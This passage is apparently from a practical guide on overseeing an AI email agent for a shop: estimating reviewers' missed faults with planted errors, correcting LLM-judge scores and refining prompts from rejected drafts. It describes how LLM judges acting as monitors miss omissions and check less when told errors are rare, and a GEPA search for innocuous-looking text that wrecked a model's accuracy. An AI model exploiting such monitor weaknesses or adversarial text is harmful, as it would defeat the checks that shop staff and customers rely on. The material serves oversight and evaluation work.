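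Each week, someone at the shop who doesn't review drafts could put an error in ten good ones, for example by changing a refund from €29 to €34, and add them to the queue. The software must keep these drafts from reaching a customer even if a reviewer approves them. The shop should tell its reviewers that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones.

Suppose the reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors over four weeks, a sensitivity of 70%. Suppose they also reject 40 of 400 ordinary drafts in a week, all correctly. Those 40 are about 70% of the faulty drafts, so about 57 drafts (40 / 0.7) were faulty and roughly 17 of them went out. The true fault rate is therefore about 14%, higher than the 10% rejection rate. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 40 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 55% to 82%, which would put the fault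 rate between about 12% and 18%.

Reviewers sometimes reject good drafts too. Let *r* be the share of all drafts that they reject, *s* their sensitivity, *f* the share of good drafts that they wrongly reject and *π* the true fault rate. Rejections come from faulty drafts that the reviewers catch and good drafts that they reject by mistake, so

*r* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*), and therefore *π* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

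This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and well known in diagnostic testing. If the shop's reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good drafts, the estimated fault rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 12%. The shop can estimate *f* by having someone carefully regrade a random sample of drafts, including rejected ones.

Repeating the check would help explain why the later week had only 12 rejections. If the reviewers still catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the fault rate has fallen from 14% to about 4%, again assuming that every rejection is right. If they now catch only 12 of 40, it has fallen only to 10%, and most of the apparent improvement comes from reviewers missing more errors.

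Planted errors can also make reviewers more attentive. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. If a shop plants only wrong refunds, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting those but not other errors.

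This benefit makes the measurement harder to interpret, because it shows the sensitivity of reviewers who expect planted errors. That sensitivity may drop again if the shop stops planting them. Extra vigilance can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that worked, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, had this side effect.

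### Why planted errors differ from real ones

A seeded check measures how well reviewers find the errors that someone thought of planting, but the agent's real errors may be harder to find. If the agent misreads an order date, it may write the whole reply to fit the wrong date. If a colleague plants the error by changing the date in a finished reply, the rest of the text may contradict it. Planted errors can also be too hard to find if the person planting them is trying to fool the reviewers.

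Realistic omissions are especially hard to create. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a test set by removing facts from notes of medical consultations. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact was still stated elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Someone who deletes one sentence from a draft customer email could likewise count it as faulty when it still answers the question.

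Measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of planted errors. In Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, AI reviewers searched ten psychology papers for 100 planted errors. Litvak notes that no one knows how these errors compare with the ones in real papers. If the shop plants 20 spelling mistakes and 20 wrong refunds, it should report sensitivity separately for each kind, because a reviewer who caught every spelling mistake but only eight of the wrong refunds would still have a combined sensitivity of 0.7.

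Reusing the agent's own past errors avoids much of this, but the choice of errors still biases the test. Errors that reviewers caught are probably easier to catch than the ones they missed, so a test made from old rejections will tend to overstate sensitivity. The shop should also include errors that the first reviewer missed but that customer complaints or a careful second reading revealed.

### Using a language model as an extra reviewer

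An LLM judge could read every draft before or after a person does, at little cost. But it makes mistakes, so the shop has to check it against human verdicts first. People grade a set of drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts on them, and the shop then counts separately the bad drafts the judge passed and the good drafts it rejected. The human graders should take more care than they do in routine review, because if they miss a fault that the judge catches, the shop will count it as the judge's mistake.

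Suppose the shop has 100 drafts that careful graders found faulty and 100 that they found good:

| | Judge flags the draft | Judge passes the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **100 faulty drafts** | 80 | 20 |
| **100 good drafts** | 10 | 90 |

The judge then reads 2,000 new drafts and flags 300, or 15%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated fault rate of (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 7%. Because most drafts are good, even a 10% false-alarm rate produces most of the flags, about 186 of the 300 by this estimate.

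Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the judge and the sample. (They treat a correct response as the positive case, so they call the judge's 80% its specificity and its 90% its sensitivity.) In their simulations, 95% intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

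For the shop, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from 0% to about 14%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false-alarm rate, which the shop has estimated from only 100 good drafts. Under their rule for dividing up the human grading, the shop would grade about 160 good drafts and 40 faulty ones, but that would only lower the top of the interval to about 13%.

The shop would learn more by having people grade 200 drafts chosen at random. If they found 14 faulty, the estimate would again be 7%, with an interval from about 4% to 11%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when a corrected judge does better than the same effort spent on human grading alone. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both good and faulty drafts, it does better only when between about 17% and 83% of the agent's drafts are good. If it is right 95% of the time, the range is about 6% to 94%. When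 an agent is nearly ready to act alone, its share of good drafts may well be above both ranges.

The comparison also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The shop can also use a judge to choose which drafts a person should reread, without using it to measure anything. In the example, a person would find about 114 faulty drafts by rereading the 300 flagged ones, but would have to reread about 1,600 drafts chosen at random to find as many.

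### Faults that the judge and the agent share

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of faulty drafts changes, but it assumes that the judge makes each kind of mistake as often as before. A prompt revision can change how often the judge makes mistakes. If the revision removes the obvious faults and leaves the subtle ones, the judge may catch 50% of the remaining faults instead of 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators not to assume that one set of human-graded examples will work for several models, and to justify using a shared set when they do. The shop should be equally cautious about applying old measurements of the judge to a new version of the prompt.

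LLM judges are known to be weak at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of LLM judge on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (chance is 50%). Rewording the judge's prompt or combining several votes didn't fix this.

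Having the model first list the facts established in the consultation, then check the note for each one, helped somewhat. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean notes. Another flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. The shop's judge could list each question in the customer's email and then check whether the draft answers it, but these results suggest it would still miss many omissions.

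People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they missed most of both. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues about legal drafts that nothing in a text shows what is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Whether this applies to the shop depends on what the reviewer can see. She can notice an unanswered question if the customer's email is beside the draft, but she can't notice a missing warning about an earlier complaint unless she opens the customer's history.

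The agent and the judge may also make the same mistake because they use the same information. If both prompts contain last year's returns policy, the judge will approve the agent's outdated answers. Using a different company's model as the judge doesn't solve this, though it may help with mistakes that come from the model itself. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false positives, which also increase when systems are combined. If three judges each independently flag 10% of good drafts, together they flag 27%.

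A judge can also check less when its prompt says that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model that checked AI-written financial briefs by looking up lines in company statements. In one experiment, 30% of the drafts were faulty, but the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft when its prompt put the figure at 3%. In another, it caught none of 25 faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one and all of them with nine. The shop's judge therefore needs access to the order record, and its prompt shouldn't mention how reliable the agent has been.

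### Remedies and their costs

The shop already has a second reviewer grade some drafts blind to check whether its reviewers agree, and this can also reveal missed faults. Regrading a tenth of the drafts takes about 80 minutes a week, at two minutes each. It tests reviewers on the agent's real errors and gives a rough estimate of how many faults both people missed. In the earlier batch of 100 drafts, each reviewer rejected five, and only two drafts were rejected by both. If they worked independently and every rejection was right, the second reviewer caught two of the five faults that the first had found, a sensitivity of 40%. Her own five rejections would then be 40% of all the faults, which implies 12 or 13 faulty drafts, of which the two reviewers together found eight. This estimate is very imprecise because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because both reviewers tend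 to miss the same difficult faults.

Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree on whether having two readers reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into a screening task did not raise sensitivity more than having two people screen. The shop could reasonably use both methods, since second readings draw on real errors and planted errors have known answers.

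Limiting reviewers' workload addresses the conditions in which complacency develops. Reading 400 drafts a week takes about 160 minutes per working day, so the shop could give two people 80 minutes each, with no phone calls or other tasks during that time. Some customers would then wait longer for a reply. Forcing reviewers to spend longer on each draft is less promising, because Becker and colleagues report that a compulsory delay before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

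Rotating reviewers might also help, since it breaks up long stretches in which a person finds nothing, but this is mostly an inference from the studies of attention. The incoming reviewer also knows the quality standard less well, so a jump in rejections after a rotation may come from a stricter reviewer rather than a worse agent.

A more demanding option is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the draft. She reads the customer's email and the order, writes down what refund is due, and only then opens the agent's reply. A wrong figure in the draft can't influence a figure she has already recorded. But she does part of the agent's work herself, and review can already be slow. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which found that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than they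 would need to write the replies themselves. The shop should probably reserve this method for refunds and a small sample of other cases.

Reviewers also need to be free to reject a draft. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that people won't stop a faulty decision if they expect to be penalized for doing so. At the shop, a target for drafts approved per hour would penalize reviewers for rejecting drafts.

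### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

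These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An agent that answers a shop's emails would not normally count as high-risk.

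Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so an operator whose agent falls under Article 14 would need to do more than tell reviewers about that bias. The article doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many faults reviewers miss.

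## How do rejected drafts become a better prompt?

Suppose the shop's reviewers rejected 40 of the week's 400 drafts and gave a short reason for each. Many of the 40 drafts will share a cause, and some causes will lie outside the prompt, so adding an instruction to the prompt for every complaint would be a poor fix. Error analysis means reading the faulty drafts, working out what went wrong in each and sorting the faults by cause before changing anything.

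### Sorting forty rejected drafts

The person analyzing the rejected drafts needs the customer's email, the order record and the agent's log, which shows each tool the agent used and what the tool returned. For each draft, she writes a plain sentence about the first thing that went wrong, because later faults often follow from it. For example, if the agent opened the wrong order, the refund, delivery date and product name may all be wrong, and the reviewer may have marked three failed criteria even though only one mistake needs fixing.

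She should write these notes before settling on categories. With a ready-made list such as "wrong fact" and "wrong tone", she would probably file a request to post back a broken kettle under "wrong fact" and lose the detail that points to the cause. Once she has all 40 notes, she groups the ones that describe the same fault and counts each group. She then goes back to the log and the prompt for several drafts in each group, to see what information and instructions the agent had when it went wrong. The result might look like this:

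| First fault | Drafts | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for broken goods back | 11 | The returns policy doesn't separate broken goods from unwanted ones | Prompt |
| Refunds more than the customer paid | 8 | The order lookup leaves out vouchers | Code |
| Explains the tracking page instead of giving the delivery date | 7 | The prompt has no example of a direct answer | Prompt |
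| Promises a refund without a date | 5 | The prompt doesn't say how long refunds take | Prompt |
| Tells the customer that the order doesn't exist | 4 | The order lookup fails at busy times | Code |
| Misses a question in a long email thread | 3 | The model loses track even with clear instructions | Who handles these emails |
| Other | 2 | No shared cause | Nothing yet |

The shop should consider both the number of faults and how serious they are when deciding what to fix first. Broken goods are the largest group, but the eight wrong refunds are serious errors, so the shop should deal with those first. The two odd faults can wait until similar ones turn up, since a rule based on a single draft is mostly a guess about the next one. The shop should also add any missed faults it learns of later.

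Rejections can rise even when the agent hasn't got worse. Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons why an agent's quality scores may fall. If the expert whose work the agent imitates has changed her methods, the agent needs new examples. If the agent itself has got worse, the operator should go back to an earlier version and review more of its work. If the criteria have changed, the operator should revise the scoring guide and rescore the old outputs. For example, if the shop decided on Monday to let customers keep broken goods, Tuesday's rejections would come from an out-of-date prompt, and going back to an older one wouldn't help.

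### Causes that a prompt can and can't fix

The shop can quickly test a suspected cause by taking one of the failed emails, adding the missing fact or a clearer instruction to the prompt by hand, and running the agent several times, because its drafts vary. If the fault disappears, the prompt was probably the problem. If the agent still goes wrong when it has everything it needs, more instructions are unlikely to help.

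Three of the causes in the table pass this test. Five drafts promise a refund without a date because the prompt lacks a fact, which can be fixed by adding a sentence saying that refunds take up to five working days. The drafts about broken goods come from an ambiguous rule. If a colleague who doesn't know the policy reads the prompt and would also ask for the kettle back, the rule is unclear. The delivery drafts need an example because it is hard to describe how direct an answer should be. The sample reply could open with "Your parcel should arrive on Friday."

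Fixing the wrong refunds requires a code change. When a customer uses a €5 voucher to buy a €34 kettle, the order lookup returns €34, so the agent refunds €34. No prompt wording can make the agent subtract a voucher it can't see, and an instruction to "take vouchers into account" might lead it to invent one. A developer has to change the lookup to return the amount paid. Until then, the shop can have the payment system refuse any refund larger than the original payment.

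A developer also needs to fix the lookup that fails at busy times, but until then the shop can instruct the agent to hand the case to a person when a lookup fails, rather than tell customers that their orders don't exist. The three long threads seem to be too hard for the model. The shop could send such threads to staff, try a stronger model, or split the work into two steps, so that the agent first lists the customer's questions and then answers them.

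In this example, the prompt caused 23 of the 40 faults and the code caused 12. Without the log, the shop might have spent weeks rewording its refund instructions.

### One instruction before and after

The prompt's original instruction on broken goods was:

> If an item arrives damaged, apologise and follow the returns policy.

The returns policy, also in the prompt, lets customers send back any item within 30 days for a refund. The agent therefore did as instructed when it asked for the kettle back. The shop changes the instruction to:

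> If an item arrives damaged, apologise and offer a refund or a replacement. Tell the customer to keep the item or throw it away. The returns policy covers only undamaged items that the customer no longer wants.

The last sentence matters because the agent can apply a new rule to cases it wasn't meant for. Without that sentence, the agent might tell a customer who simply dislikes her kettle to keep it and accept a refund.

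The shop should make this change separately from any others. If it also rewrote the delivery instruction and added two sample replies, and rejections then fell from 40 to 25, it wouldn't know which change had helped or whether one of them had done harm. The shop can test each change in less than a week by running the agent again on saved emails. It also has to test the new instruction on emails that weren't used to write it.

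### When corrections pile up

After a few months of this, the prompt may contain instructions that conflict. Suppose the shop added "always offer a replacement first" in March because refunds were costing too much, and "refund at once if the customer asks" in May after complaints. When a customer with a broken kettle asks for her money back, both instructions apply, and the agent may follow either. Adding a third instruction about kettles would only hide the conflict. The shop should merge the two into "offer a replacement first, unless the customer has asked for a refund."

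Whoever edits the prompt can more easily avoid such conflicts by first looking for existing instructions on the same subject and changing those where possible. The shop should also keep a note, outside the text that the agent reads, of when and why it added each instruction. If the reason no longer holds, the shop can then delete the instruction without worrying that a forgotten fault will return.

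Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* describes what happened when the software company let its corrections accumulate. Its agent, Buzz, reviews more than a thousand social media mentions of the company each week, recommends whether to reply, and drafts replies that staff use as a starting point for their own. Buzz's first prompt was a long checklist of what to write in each situation. The drafts were robotic, and the agent failed in any situation the list didn't cover. Warp replaced the checklist with a shorter set of principles, such as being helpful rather than defensive, and reports that the drafts improved.

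But when Warp had the agent revise its own instructions after each correction, the agent turned the corrections back into narrow rules. After a complaint that one reply sounded too much like marketing, it added a rule against mentioning prices in the first sentence. Warp wanted a broader principle, that the agent should show empathy to a person who is venting before selling them anything. The company therefore wrote separate instructions for learning from corrections, which require the agent to find the underlying cause, ask whether it applies beyond the case at hand, and check the existing principles before sharpening, deleting or adding one. Once a day the agent proposes an edit, along with the feedback behind it, and a person approves the edit before it takes effect.

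Warp's preference for principles works better for tone than for policy. An agent couldn't work out from a general principle about being helpful that this shop lets customers keep broken kettles but asks them to return unwanted ones. The shop has to state such rules exactly, but two or three sentences can probably cover apologies and greetings.

Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a looser approach to who may edit prompts. His company keeps its prompts in shared documents, most of which any employee can change, and the agents' chat messages link to the prompts behind them. Larson intended the owners of each workflow to do most of the refining, but the most valuable source of improvements has been a central team that answers complaints in a chat channel and skims the agents' work every day. The team also uses a language model to read the logs and help revise shared instructions.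 A dashboard counts runs and errors, but the company doesn't yet evaluate whether each run achieved its purpose.

Open editing makes sense for internal tools, where colleagues can quickly complain about a bad change. It suits the shop less well, because each change to the prompt weakens the earlier verdicts as evidence for granting autonomy. If the shop saved every version and approved each change, as Warp does, it could at least tell which version a verdict applies to. Neither account includes before-and-after measurements, and Warp also sells the software Buzz runs on.

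### Learning from edits

When a reviewer edits a draft instead of rejecting it, she provides a version she was willing to send, but not her reason for the changes. If she shortens a reply from nine sentences to four, she may dislike long emails in general, or she may think this customer was in a hurry.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, a method that tries to infer the reasons for a user's edits automatically. A language model compares each draft with the edited version and writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits, such as "informal, short, no closing". CIPHER stores the description with a numerical summary of the case. For a new case, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past cases (one or five in the tests), combines them, and adds the result to the prompt.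 If the user barely changes a draft, CIPHER keeps the description it used for that draft.

Gao and colleagues tested this on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 served as the agent and also played the user, who had a different hidden preference for each type of document. They measured the total edit distance, counted in tokens:

| | Summaries | Emails |
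|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and almost three-quarters for emails, but its descriptions of users' preferences were often inaccurate. In the version that did best on emails, the description was closer to the right preference than to the other three only 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A partly wrong description can evidently still save work, but the shop shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of what a reviewer wants.

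Three people also edited 20 summaries from CIPHER and from the agent that had the true preference, in a blind test. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the other agent's. But the researchers had told them which preference to apply, so even in this test people weren't deciding for themselves what to change. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in early 2024.

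Weber and Taneja propose a simpler approach, which is to store the corrections themselves. Their system keeps pairs of rejected and preferred outputs and retrieves relevant ones for each new case. A correction can take effect within hours, and the operator can withdraw it later. But Gao and colleagues found that giving the agent the five most similar past edits as examples reduced editing for summaries and made almost no difference for emails. On the email task, this method also used more than five times as many tokens as CIPHER.

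#### One reviewer's taste

Gao and colleagues set out to learn one user's preferences, which suits a personal writing assistant. In a shop with several reviewers, the reviewers' preferences may conflict. If one of them changes every "Hi" to "Dear", a method like CIPHER may learn to write "Dear", and her colleague may then start changing it back. The agent would need fewer edits when the first reviewer is working, but its drafts would be no better for customers.

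Even a genuine preference can do harm when applied outside the setting where it arose. Gao and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that inferred a single preference for all cases. Compared with no learning, both methods reduced editing for emails, but one increased editing for summaries by 20% and the other by 35%.

The shop can guard against both problems by sorting edits before using them to improve the prompt. Edits that fix a serious or ordinary fault go into the error analysis with the rejections. The shop keeps style edits separate and adds a style rule only when two reviewers have independently made the same change, or when the person responsible for the shop's tone decides the change matters. Each style rule should also specify the type of email it applies to.

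### Having a model criticise the prompt

A language model can do much of the analysis itself. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ProTeGi, which dates from when GPT-3.5 was new. ProTeGi runs a prompt on 64 examples with known answers, collects the mistakes in groups of four, and asks a model what in the prompt might have caused them. The researchers call these criticisms "gradients", by analogy with the numerical signals that guide neural network training. The model then edits the prompt to address each criticism and also writes some reworded versions.

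This creates many candidate prompts, and testing each one on every example would take many model calls, so ProTeGi tests them on small random samples and spends more of its tests on the promising ones. It keeps the best four and repeats the process for several rounds. Keeping several candidates, called beam search, did slightly better than keeping only the best one. Keeping only the best can lead to a prompt that no small edit improves.

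Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech. Scores rose by an average of 15.3% over the original prompts. But they reported the best test score among four final candidates, and with only 150 test cases, that score will be partly due to luck. Classification is also an easier setting than customer email, because every example has one right answer that a computer can check.

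#### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, extended this approach to agents that take several steps and use tools. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a simple prompt and two sets of examples, one to learn from and one for choosing between prompts. It then repeats these steps until it has used up a set number of runs:

1. Pick one of the prompts found so far and run the agent with it on three examples from the learning set.
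2. Record the agent's reasoning and tool calls, a score for each run, and written feedback such as an error message or a list of failed criteria.
3. Have a language model read all of this, work out which instructions led to success or failure, and write a revised prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this step reflection.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same three examples. If it scores higher, keep it and score it on the whole of the second set.

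At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the second set.

The "Pareto" part is the rule for picking a prompt in the first step. If GEPA always picked the prompt with the highest average, it could lose one that handles cases the leader fails. Suppose prompt A passes 80 of the shop's 100 saved emails, and prompt B passes only 70, including eight about broken goods that A fails. GEPA keeps B because it does better than A on those eight. It drops prompt C, which passes 60 emails, because A passes all of those too. GEPA then picks at random between A and B, with better odds for the prompt that leads or ties on more emails. Later revisions can build on B's handling of broken goods even though A is better overall.

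Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with always picking the best prompt, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's rule raised the average score across four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best prompt.

GEPA can use a reviewer's written reasons as feedback, so the shop could give it the 40 rejected drafts with their comments. Scoring is harder because GEPA used an average of about 3,900 runs per benchmark, most of them to compare prompts. At two minutes per run, a person would need about 130 hours to judge them all. The shop would therefore need an LLM judge, and GEPA would favour prompts whose replies the judge scores highly. If the judge misses unanswered questions, the shop could end up with a prompt that scores well but leaves more questions unanswered.

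The same method can find text that makes a prompt worse. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt for competition mathematics. Adding some trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Ordinary corrections are unlikely to do so much damage, because this was a deliberate search for the worst case. But the result shows that irrelevant text can change how a model follows an instruction, which is another reason to delete rules that the shop no longer needs.

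### Adding entries without rewriting the whole prompt

When a model revises a prompt, it often rewrites the whole text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that this can erase earlier improvements, a problem they call context collapse. They studied an earlier method in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. A related problem, brevity bias, is the tendency for repeated revision to replace specific advice with short, general instructions.

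At the shop, a rewrite might turn the three sentences about damaged items into "handle returns politely and in line with policy". This reads well but omits the one detail the agent needed. A person would notice the deletion when comparing the old and new prompts line by line, but probably not when reading only the new one.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) treats the prompt as a list of entries, which avoids full rewrites. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. While working on a task, the agent marks which entries were useful or misleading. A second step, which uses the same model, draws lessons from the result, and a third turns these into new entries or changes to old ones. Ordinary software then merges the changes into the list, so all other entries stay exactly as they were. A separate step removes near-duplicates.

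An operator can use the format without the automation. If the shop numbers its instructions and records which one caused each faulty draft, it can see, for example, that instruction 14 caused six this month. The format doesn't resolve contradictions by itself, because two conflicting entries may not be similar enough to count as duplicates.

The two methods' developers disagree about how long a prompt should be. Agrawal and colleagues count short prompts as an advantage of GEPA, since operators pay for every token the model reads. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an older optimiser that fills prompts with worked examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. They report that long prompts needn't cost much more, because providers can store and reuse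 text that stays the same between requests. In one test, this cut the charge for input by 83%.

Both may be right about different tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions from several documents often needs only brief instructions, and one of the GEPA paper's benchmarks tests that kind of task. The shop's returns policy, by contrast, is full of exceptions that the agent can't guess. The shop should shorten its prompt by removing duplicates and outdated rules, but keep any exception that still applies.

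### How large the gains are

The following scores are averages out of 100. In every case, the method had access to correct answers or automatic scoring while it revised the prompt. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as email. The financial tasks involve labelling company reports and doing calculations.

| Method | Who ran the test | Benchmarks and model | Before | After |
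|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Its developers | Six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| GEPA | Its developers | Six benchmarks, Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| GEPA | ACE's developers | AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| ACE | Its developers | AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| GEPA | ACE's developers | Two financial tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| ACE | Its developers | Two financial tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

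GEPA gained 10 to 12 points in its developers' tests but only 3 to 4 in a rival team's. The tasks and models differed, which may explain much of the gap. A team promoting its own method also has less reason to get the best results from a competing one. ACE's figures come from its own developers too, so an operator should probably expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

The gains also varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA added 31 points on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, but only about 5 on following precise instructions. Without HotpotQA, the average gain would have been about 8 points. PUPA may be the benchmark most like the shop's work, because the system must get useful help from an outside model without revealing personal details. GEPA raised the PUPA score from 79 to 94.

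These methods are cheap to run if a computer does the scoring. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on all six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini. On AppWorld, ACE took 357 runs and under three hours, while GEPA took 1,434 runs and fifteen hours. Retraining a model's weights takes more runs. On Qwen3 8B, a reinforcement learning method used 24,000 runs per benchmark and averaged 48.9, six points below GEPA, although it beat GEPA on one of the two mathematics benchmarks.

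Some of the benefit may carry over to a different model. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had its prompts break on a newer model. The GEPA result is more encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models.

Poor feedback can cancel these gains. Zhang and colleagues also had ACE learn as it worked, without access to correct answers. On AppWorld, performance still improved a great deal because the agent could see whether its code had worked. On labelling financial reports, where it had no such signal, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. The shop's feedback is somewhere between these two cases. If a reviewer accepts a wrong refund, an automatic method may count the draft as a success and add its reasoning to the prompt.

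None of the figures in the table come from people reviewing an agent's drafts at work. The accounts by Warp and Larson involve real users but contain no comparable measurements. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that detailed human guidance helps. In the study, an agent designed tests for other AI agents, and a lower score meant a harder and therefore better test. The model Muse Spark scored 90 on a test that the agent had designed alone. On a test of judging replies to peer reviewers, it scored 84 when a person had given the designing agent a one-sentence aim, and 44 when the person had written a detailed specification and chosen the source material. The study had few runs, and designing tests is very different from answering emails, but the result is consistent with the advice to have reviewers give reasons.

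### An automated loop and its stopping rule

OpenAI's guide to self-evolving agents presents three methods for revising a prompt. In the first, people rate a batch of outputs and add comments, and OpenAI's platform uses these to write a new prompt. They can stop when positive feedback reaches 80%, when further rounds bring little improvement, or when they have fixed every known fault. The second method is a loop that runs without people, and the third uses GEPA.

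In the automated loop, an agent summarises a section of a pharmaceutical document, and four automatic checks score the summary on chemical names, length, similarity to the source, and overall quality as judged by a language model. If the summary falls short, another model receives the prompt, the section, the summary and the reasons for the low scores, and writes a new prompt. The example code allows three attempts per section. The guide recommends alerting an engineer when a loop reaches its limit without success. Its code saves every version of the prompt so the operator can go back to an earlier one.

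The stopping rule is too lenient for a task where errors can be serious. The loop accepts a summary that passes three of the four checks or has an average score of at least 0.85. In the guide's example, a summary includes only half of the required chemical names but passes the other three checks, so the loop would accept it and leave the prompt unchanged. The shop's quality bar already rules this out, because a single serious fault fails a draft.

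Another weakness is that the loop picks the prompt with the highest total score across its attempts, so a mediocre version with many attempts can beat a better one with few. An average would be fairer, although the average of one or two attempts is unreliable too. The loop also writes a completely new prompt in response to a single section, so it may lose details that mattered for earlier ones.

OpenAI presents the code as a simplified example that runs on only five sections and recommends adding safeguards before real use. For the shop, the most useful safeguard would be to have the model propose changes to one instruction at a time and have a person compare each proposal with the drafts that prompted it. The 40 rejections a week have perhaps five or six causes among them, so this is little work compared with the thirteen hours reviewers already spend reading drafts.

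## How can an operator tell that the revised prompt is better?

The shop has reworded its instruction on broken goods and can rerun the agent on the eleven emails that led to the change, but good drafts on those emails would be weak evidence about how it will handle next week's. The shop picked these emails because their drafts failed, and an agent's drafts vary, so some might have passed on a second try with the old prompt. If the agent got such emails right half the time, five or six of the eleven would pass with no change to the prompt. The shop also had these emails in view when it wrote the new wording. An instruction about cracked kettle lids might fix several of the eleven drafts without helping the agent answer the next customer with a broken toaster.

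In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured how misleading such a test can be. They had GPT-5 revise a prompt for deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. When GPT-5 didn't see the 64 test cases, the revised prompt got 47 right, up from 44 with the original prompt. When GPT-5 received the same cases as feedback, the revised prompt got 61 right. This was a small side experiment, but an operator who saw only the second result would have expected a gain more than five times too large.

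### Two sets of saved cases

The shop therefore needs two sets of past emails, a regression set and a held-out set. It runs every new version of the prompt on the regression set to catch old faults that return. It keeps the held-out set away from whoever edits the prompt and uses it only to measure how well the prompt works.

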